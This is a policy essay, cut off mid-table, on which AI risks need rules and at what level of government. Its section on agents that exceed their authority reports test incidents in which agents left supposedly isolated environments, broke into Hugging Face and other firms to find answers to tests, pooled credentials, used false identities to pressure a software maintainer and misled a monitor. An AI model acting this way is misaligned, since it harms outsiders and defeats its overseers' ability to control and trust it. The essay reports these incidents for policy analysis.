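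This is the best evidence that chatbots do not turn novices into capable virologists, but they may still help. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Because only nine people finished the core tasks, the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the share who finished them. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

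Several developers added safeguards before these laboratory results existed. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies did so for new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. The protections included filters that scan conversations for dangerous biology and block the answers.

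"Could not rule out" is a much weaker finding than "found", but the companies had practical reasons to act on it. A written test can show that a model is safe only if the model fails, and by 2025 the leading models were passing. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked practical questions about problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. A laboratory trial would be more informative, but it takes months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Leaving out a necessary filter could also contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than annoying some legitimate biologists with an unnecessary one.

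Sceptics answer that information was never the main obstacle. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs suitable materials, equipment and laboratory skills that take years to learn. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet it failed to make effective weapons from anthrax or botulinum toxin. In 1995 it used a chemical agent, sarin, instead, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even the Soviet and American state programmes struggled to pass practical skills from one team to another.

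The laboratory trial supports the sceptics, since about 94% of participants failed whether or not they had a model. But the virology test suggests that models can supply some of the troubleshooting advice a novice once needed from a colleague. The most concerning user may therefore be someone with some training and laboratory access who gets stuck. A trial of complete beginners provides little evidence about such a person. Controls on materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be useful whichever side is right, because they do not depend on how the buyer learned what to order.

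### Agents that exceed their authority

Cyberattacks and biological weapons require a person with bad intentions, but an agent can also do damage that nobody intends, by taking actions its operators never permitted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real outsiders during hacking tests. All three had left out some of the protections that public products have, to measure the models' full capabilities.

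The most serious case began at OpenAI in July. The company was testing several models, chiefly an internal research model about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment it believed had no route to the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. According to an earlier OpenAI statement (2026), they also accessed four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

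Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident with the independent testing organisation METR. It counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, whereas early news coverage had described a single agent. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

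Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, partly with its own AI models, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, having missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

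OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that both the models' behaviour and its own precautions were at fault. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had the right answer but misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

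When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running during the test. OpenAI committed to pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

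Some experts objected to the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said that the agent had cheated to complete the task it was given. Woodward was right that nothing suggests a wish to rebel, though the damage to Hugging Face did not depend on the motive. But OpenAI's later investigation found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group, which is harder to describe as merely following instructions.

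OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three outside organisations, each by a different Claude model. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup built by an outside partner left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. Harmful code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems, and the model also entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

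Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The models had pursued the task recklessly and explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

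The longer investigation also found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the problem. One of its new monitoring methods would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company agreed to an independent review by METR and paused training in some environments while it added monitoring and strengthened their isolation.

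AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

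AISI concluded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had not prohibited it either, because it had assumed that the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary. AISI could not establish whether or when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

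Less dramatic cases occur in ordinary use. According to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected nearly 700 reports of AI agents acting against their users' direct orders between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of reports rose fivefold over that period. As with the incident databases, wider use may explain part of the growth.

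### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Victims, security agencies and AI companies have all observed criminals and spies using AI in real break-ins. The evidence is weaker on how much damage AI has added. Many of the same attackers would have exploited many of the same flaws without AI, only more slowly, and no published figure isolates the additional damage.

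The evidence that agents pose this danger is unusually good, because the testers kept detailed records and two of the three opened them to outside investigators within weeks. It is much less clear how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. The worst behaviour came from models with reduced protections, on very hard tasks that called for hacking. Most customers never create those conditions, but developers routinely do when they test new models, and a criminal with an open-weight model of similar ability could too.

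The evidence that AI has increased the danger of biological weapons is the weakest of the three. The absence of an attack is not very reassuring, because biological attacks were so rare before chatbots that several years without one would be likely even if AI had doubled the risk. The written trials probably overstate the danger, since an attack takes more than a good plan. The laboratory trial may understate it, because today's models are better than the ones tested. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and participants who have some training would do more to settle the question than another written test.

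## Which of these risks need rules now?

It could take years to settle how much chatbots help would-be bioterrorists, and lawmakers have to decide what to do in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A rule written too early may be useless or harmful and hard to remove, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The EU's compute thresholds are an example of how quickly an early rule can become outdated.

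Waiting to make rules does not guarantee better evidence, because developers hold much of it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once. Duties to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence. If a registration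 rule covers too many companies, the main result is some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for a single reporting duty, but less so for all 15 measures on their list, which include outside risk assessments and regular monitoring reports. A company might also have to meet these requirements in different forms for several governments.

### Five tests of urgency

A rule is urgent if delay would be costly and the rule would actually help. Five tests follow from that.

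How urgently a risk needs rules depends partly on its severity, meaning how many people the harm affects during the delay and how badly. It also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can reverse a death or recall an open-weight model.

Climate economists have studied how irreversibility affects the value of waiting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Waiting can be the better choice if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but the planner should act early if scientists learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

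The third test is whether the AI harms people other than its users. Someone who gets poor answers from a chatbot can switch to another, which gives the developer a reason to improve. But when a stranger uses Grok to undress a woman in a photo, she is not xAI's customer. Bengio and colleagues use such images as an example of market failure, because the harm falls on the victim rather than the company. Competition is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. Children and people in crisis are a harder case, because they are users but may not be able to protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

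Speed of growth is the fourth test. A harm that doubles every year will be four times as large by the end of a two-year legislative process. Speed also affects how safely people can learn about a technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, from learning by waiting, which delays its benefits. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), they show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. A legislature that can act only once every few years would struggle to run such a limit.

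Finally, a workable remedy must exist. A rule that doesn't reduce a harm only adds costs, however severe the harm is. This test is the easiest to neglect after a scandal, when legislators want to be seen acting.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these tests interact. Suppose a harm costs $2 billion a year, and a legislature can pass a rule now or wait two years for better evidence. The rule would cut the harm by 20%, so passing it now averts $0.8 billion over the two years. Complying with it costs companies $0.4 billion. There is also a 30% chance that the rule is a bad one that costs $1 billion to undo, which adds an expected cost of $0.3 billion. Acting now therefore gains $0.1 billion:

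0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

If the rule cuts the harm by 10%, it averts $0.4 billion and acting now loses $0.3 billion. Acting now breaks even if the rule cuts the harm by 17.5%, but legislators can rarely predict a rule's effect that precisely.

A sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, can make a bad rule less costly to undo. If a rule has a 30% chance of being a mistake, and the clause cuts the cost of undoing it from $1 billion to $200 million, the expected cost falls from $300 million to $60 million.

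| Billions of dollars over two years (invented) | 20% cut | 10% cut | 20% cut with sunset | 10% cut with sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Compliance | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Expected cost of undoing a bad rule | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Net result of acting now | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.34 | −0.06 |

The clause lowers the break-even point to 11.5%, but a divided legislature may let a good rule lapse. With a 20% cut, the rule is worth $0.2 billion a year after compliance costs, so a 25% chance of a one-year lapse costs $0.05 billion on average. That still leaves most of the clause's benefit.

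The result also changes if the harm grows. If it doubles to $4 billion in the second year, the original rule averts $1.2 billion of harm, and acting now gains $0.5 billion even without a sunset clause.

Compliance costs are easy to underestimate because they should include useful products that nobody launches. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) compares this with drug approval, where a regulator who approves a drug that kills someone faces hearings and headlines, but the patients who die waiting for a good drug go unnoticed.

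This kind of calculation works badly for rare catastrophes because the result depends heavily on the assumed probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a rule costing $0.4 billion over two years would halve its probability during that time. If the probability is one in 1,000 a year, the rule averts an expected loss of $1 billion and is well worth having. If it is one in 100,000 a year, the rule averts an expected loss of only $10 million, far less than it costs.

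Nobody can measure which of those probabilities is closer to the truth, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophes have no comparable history or precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

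A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Averages also hide whether a loss can be recovered. An insurer that loses money on one policy can make it back on others, but a society may not recover from an epidemic that kills a large part of its population.

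Narayanan and Kapoor suggest preferring policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. Screening synthetic DNA orders meets that standard, but a ban on publishing capable open-weight models fails it because the ban would greatly harm researchers and small companies even if the danger turned out to be negligible.

### Present harms or future catastrophes

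In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued similarly in *Scientific American* that year. People who hold this view say that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms such as discrimination and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe. The article objects that both sides overlook the global South, where disinformation campaigns, such as those in Kenya, were causing damage before today's chatbots existed.

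*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial by arguing that a large enough danger deserves serious attention even if it is unlikely. Such attention could come at the expense of present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about those harms. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines about AI catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up found no such drop.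 In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this result as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because the experiments measured only what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. Legislative committees have limited time and regulators have limited budgets, so the two concerns could still compete for that time and money even if people can hold both at once.

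Those who put catastrophic misuse first argue mainly that the harm could be irreversible and that AI is advancing quickly. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", including early signs of deception by AI models. By November the worry had become more urgent. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports predictions that AI could be training more powerful successors without human help as early as summer 2027. Some safety advocates have concluded that it is too late for legislation, but Hashim and colleagues reject that view as defeatist and premature.

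Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and later asked Congress again to regulate all frontier companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Many of the objections concern who would write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Amodei's warning may still be true, but his financial interest is a good reason for legislators to get their evidence and draft laws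 from someone else.

### Resilience instead of control over models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. In their example, a phishing attacker asks a model to summarise someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or theft, so its developer must either block a great deal of legitimate work or let the attacker through. Email filters and browser warnings work better because they operate where the attack arrives, whoever or whatever wrote the message.

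They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which aims to keep powerful models in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Nonproliferation fails all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. It also concentrates the market, so a flaw in one model affects many more products.

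The journalist Derek Thompson finds this persuasive for jobs but not for security. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concludes that AI is not a normal technology, because new models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not predict. He thinks this can justify governments in stopping companies from releasing some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software to keep it from criminals.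 Courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They also point out that security researchers have for years had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained the most because they had better access to their own systems.

The essay concedes that restricting access to the strongest models may help in the short term by giving defenders a few months to prepare before open-weight models catch up. It also concedes that resilience requires many public bodies to pass laws, spend money and cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. This second point is a current worry because, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

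The attacks of autumn 2026 fit the resilience argument well, since intruders mostly exploited familiar weaknesses that an update would have fixed. The break-ins by AI agents that summer fit it less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot that steals paperclips because its owner wants them quickly, and argued that its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it serious responsibilities. OpenAI's agents behaved rather like that robot when they broke into Hugging Face for test answers. OpenAI did stop and investigate, in line with that argument, but only after the agents had harmed another company. Hugging Face's own defences contained the intrusion, which is an example of resilience. Better isolation and monitoring could have prevented it, but only OpenAI, as the developer, could have provided them.

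Some critics who reject the premise that AI is normal technology accept much of the policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that precisely because AI is abnormal, governments must not slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

### Whether existing law is enough

Chisholm argues that AI is already regulated because most laws apply to conduct, whatever technology someone uses. Fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, and civil-rights law covers a lender's algorithm as well as its staff. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada negligent after its chatbot invented a refund policy, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm also prefers courts because judges learn from actual disputes, while a statute drafted in alarm may write mistaken assumptions into law.

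A version of this argument also comes from the left. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) recommends relying on existing laws rather than panicking. Wimbish and Dayen are particularly suspicious of proposals to let the largest AI companies coordinate a slowdown, which they regard as a cartel.

Existing law worked well in the Air Canada case because the passenger knew who had misled him, had the conversation as evidence and could sue a company able to pay. A victim of voice cloning often has none of those advantages. Bengio and colleagues add that harm from AI is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be divided among several companies and the user. Liability offers little protection against a catastrophe, because no developer could pay $1 trillion in damages.

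Liability can even discourage companies from recording evidence. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury. A legal duty to document risks removes the option of keeping no record. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is dishonest.

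The Grok scandal partly supports each side. British and European regulators already had laws that covered much of the conduct, as Chisholm would expect, but their investigations have been slow. A new statute would not necessarily have sped them up, since the same officials would still have had to investigate and prove a breach.

Chisholm does allow for new rules before anyone is hurt, if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and tailor the remedy to the danger. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which Casper and colleagues also list. A narrow duty to report dangerous failures during testing could pass Chisholm's test, because no general law requires a developer to tell anyone about them.

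### Applying the tests

The table applies the five tests to the main risks. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far. A rule "now" does not have to be a rule on models.

| Risk | Severity | Irreversible? | Victims are outsiders? | Growth | Workable remedy? | Rule now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent | Serious, with many victims | Largely, because copies spread | Yes | Fast | Yes: block edits of real people, remove images | Yes |
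| Fraud and impersonation | Large losses in total | Partly | Usually | Probably fast | Partly: verify advertisers, share warnings with banks | Yes, mainly for platforms and banks |
| Dependence and self-harm | Fatal in the worst cases | In the worst cases | No, but some are children or in crisis | Unknown | Partly: crisis safeguards | Yes for children, less clear for adults |
| False information and bad advice | Usually modest, sometimes grave | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unknown | Partly: existing negligence law | Not generally |
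| Fewer jobs for young workers | Possibly large | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Unclear | No, collect better data |
| Cyberattacks | Large | Partly | Yes | Fast | Partly: faster updates, help for weak defenders | Yes, mainly for defences |
| Biological weapons | Potentially extreme | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly: DNA screening, filters on models | Yes, if cheap |
| Agents that exceed their authority | Limited so far, potentially large | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Yes: isolation, monitoring, incident reports | Yes, for testing and reporting |

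Judged on all the tests together, sexual images have the strongest case for rules now. The harm is well documented, the victims had no say, and xAI's restrictions on the Grok account showed that a remedy existed. Biological weapons rank first only for someone who gives great weight to how severe and irreversible the harm would be.

More evidence would not settle that choice. Even if two people agreed that one rule would prevent 100,000 abusive images a year and another would reduce the chance of a deadly epidemic by one in 10,000, they could still disagree about which to pass first. They might also disagree about liberty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, but someone who fears an epidemic may think this gives too much freedom to the people taking the risk. Rules on companion chatbots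 raise a more ordinary version of this disagreement, because some adults find comfort in a relationship that others consider harmful.

Other parts of the ranking depend on facts that researchers could find out. If current models gave trained biologists no practical help, filters on biology questions would have little purpose, and removing them would spare scientists from having legitimate requests blocked. If open-weight models reliably catch up within months, restricting the best closed models provides only a short delay, and money for hospital computer systems becomes more urgent than a licensing scheme. Self-harm could move up or down the ranking. OpenAI can see how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis and could test whether changing its safeguards leads more of them to seek help, but outside researchers can't run that test without its cooperation.

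## At which level of government should a rule be made?

A city council cannot test whether a model can help someone grow a virus, and an international body has little reason to decide whether ten-year-olds may use a chatbot for homework. Most AI rules are harder to assign to a level of government, but a theory that economists originally developed for taxes, schools and pollution helps.

### When local choice is better

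The American economist Wallace Oates published the central result, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. If a rule affects only the people of the place that adopts it, and making it centrally saves no money, then letting each place choose how strict the rule should be leaves people at least as well off as any uniform standard would. It usually leaves them better off, because places differ in what they want and what it costs them.

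A uniform national rule can cost households far more in some places than in others. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water by 80% nationwide. According to Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, this cost less than $1 per household a year in a large district such as New York City and more than $300 in very small rural ones, because water treatment is much cheaper on a large scale. The agency expected the rule to save 20 to 30 lives a year nationally, though the true number could have been zero. Oates thought the money spent in rural districts would have saved more lives if it had gone to cancer screening.

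The theorem fails when effects cross borders. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) contrasts tap water, which affects almost only the people who drink it, with carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Many pollutants, such as those that cause acid rain, do some damage locally and some in neighboring areas. A local government that ignores the damage to its neighbors will set too weak a limit.

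Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, review a model in which local choice wins if these spillovers are weak and central choice wins if they are strong. An invented example shows where the balance tips. Two towns each set the strictness of a rule, s₁ and s₂. Left alone, the first would choose 2 and the second 6. Each unit of strictness in one town also gives the other a benefit of k, which neither council takes into account. Their combined welfare is:

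W = (2s₁ − s₁²/2) + (6s₂ − s₂²/2) + k(s₁ + s₂)

The two towns' combined welfare is highest when s₁ = 2 + k and s₂ = 6 + k. The table shows how much welfare they lose, relative to this maximum, if each town chooses for itself, if a national government imposes the best single rule, or if it sets the best minimum and lets the towns go further.

| Spillover (k) | Local choice | Uniform national rule | National minimum |
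|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The uniform rule does better than local choice when k is greater than 2, half the gap between what the two towns want. The minimum never does worse than either, because it can be set low enough to amount to local choice or high enough to amount to a uniform rule. The minimum would look less attractive if a strict town imposed costs on outsiders, for example by forcing a company to redesign a product for everyone.

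Critics of local choice also fear a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. Evidence from environmental rules is mixed. Research reviewed by Oates found that new plants in polluting industries started up 26% to 45% more often in areas with looser air rules. But three studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed many environmental duties back to the states, found that states did not lower their standards to compete. An AI developer can't escape a rule by moving its offices if the rule applies to anyone who sells in the territory. It can still threaten to withhold its product, which works better against a small state than against a large market.

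### Subsidiarity and laboratories

European treaties turn a similar idea into law. Under the principle of *subsidiarity*, the EU may act in areas where it shares power with its member countries only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. If a third of the votes held by national parliaments go against a draft law on this ground, whoever proposed it must review it. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* records three such reviews, only one of which ended with the draft being withdrawn. As of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a law for breaching the principle.

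Legislators therefore mostly have to judge subsidiarity for themselves, and they can do so briefly. The AI Act's justification, on the European Commission's *Recital 176* page, is a single sentence asserting that member countries could not sufficiently achieve the Act's aims. An earlier recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that diverging national rules may fragment the market. Fragmentation is a good reason for common duties on model makers, who sell the same model in 27 countries. It is a weaker reason for the Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools (mentioned in Digital Watch's *EU finalises AI code as 2025 compliance deadline approaches*), because software in a Portuguese classroom doesn't affect a pupil in Poland. The better argument for that ban is that every child in the EU should have the same basic rights, which is a moral claim that the economic theory doesn't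 address.

Americans often defend local variety as a way to learn. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. In a dissent quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". One successful experiment was emissions trading, which several states tried in the 1970s and 1980s. Oates doubts that Congress would have adopted a national scheme for sulphur in 1990 without their experience.

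Brandeis's condition about risk to others matters a great deal for AI. If one state requires companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations and its neighbour does not, researchers can compare the results, and nobody elsewhere is worse off. But a state that invited developers to publish dangerous open-weight models would expose people in other states and countries to the risk.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

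For AI, the theory comes down to four questions. How far does the harm spread? Who controls the point at which someone could prevent it? Which government has the staff to notice a breach and the legal power to act? What problems arise if the rules differ from place to place?

Which government can control the developer should be considered separately from where the harm occurs, because the developer and the victim may be on different continents. None of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied can regulate at the point where a model gets its capabilities. California can, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so it has more control at that point than France or Japan.

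Staff and legal power are often in different offices. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on its results. Oates did not think a lack of local experts was a decisive reason to centralise, since a national agency can do the research and share it. Sharing research works for advice on classroom software, but less well for model testing, where the tester may need access that a developer will not give to every city that asks.

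Several factors favour local rules for chatbots in classrooms. If a chatbot explains fractions badly or does pupils' homework for them, the harm stays mostly with the pupils in that school. Parents in different places disagree about how much AI they want. The school controls when and at what age pupils use the chatbot, and teachers can see what happens. A supplier can usually switch off a feature for one district at little cost.

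A teacher cannot find out how an AI model responds to thousands of children who mention self-harm, and a small district can't make a large supplier hand over its test results. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) compares federal, state and municipal uses, and associates city projects in particular with worries about privacy and dependence on a supplier. A higher level of government can set a minimum standard for children's safety and write purchase terms that every district can use. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases, which Schwab and colleagues describe, specifies the evidence a supplier must produce.

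**Fake intimate images.** When a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate, the school can discipline the pupil and support the victim, and local police can investigate. But neither can recall the copies, which may be in several countries within hours, or change the software that made the image. A national or EU regulator has a better chance of getting the copies removed and the software changed, because the companies that make the software and run the platforms want access to its market.

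The EU's new ban on systems that make such images puts responsibility on those companies. The version under negotiation in April 2026 had a narrow exception for systems with effective technical safeguards, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so a company could comply by redesigning its product. Hardly any government wants to permit these images, so differences between countries' rules are little burden to a law-abiding company. A dishonest company can exploit those differences by running its website from the country with the weakest enforcement.

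An attacker in one country can use a model that helps find software flaws against a hospital in another. To prevent the damage, the model's developer can watch for suspicious accounts, the software maker can fix the flaw, and the hospital can install the fix. Few governments employ anyone who can test such a model, so testing belongs at national or EU level, preferably with the results shared.

If one country delays the model's release and its neighbours do not, that country's defenders have to wait while foreign attackers may already have the model. Governments therefore have good reason to coordinate who gets access and when. A city can do nothing about access, but if it runs the hospital or the waterworks, it has to replace the old computers there.

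**A model that may help make a pathogen** poses a risk closest to Oates's climate case. Climate damage depends on the sum of every country's emissions, so one careless country adds only its own share, but an epidemic can begin with one release. The danger therefore depends mostly on the most careless developer or DNA supplier, and strict rules in fifty countries do little about the risk from a country with lax ones.

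That points to an international rule. Testing a model for this danger also takes virologists and sometimes secret information, which national governments are more likely to have than anyone else. Treaties are slow and hard to agree, so the countries that host frontier developers matter most in the meantime. A smaller group of countries can help if it includes the right members. Oates describes a compact among north-eastern American states to reduce ozone pollution. Some of the necessary cuts would have cost less than a tenth as much in states outside the group. An agreement on dangerous models that left out the United States or China would have the same defect.

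None of the four cases belongs entirely to one level. The table shows a reasonable division of the work.

| Case | School or city | State, national or EU | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a classroom | Decide whether and how to use it | Minimum protections, shared purchase terms | Little |
| Fake intimate images | Discipline, police work, help for victims | Duties on software makers and platforms | Cooperation against foreign websites |
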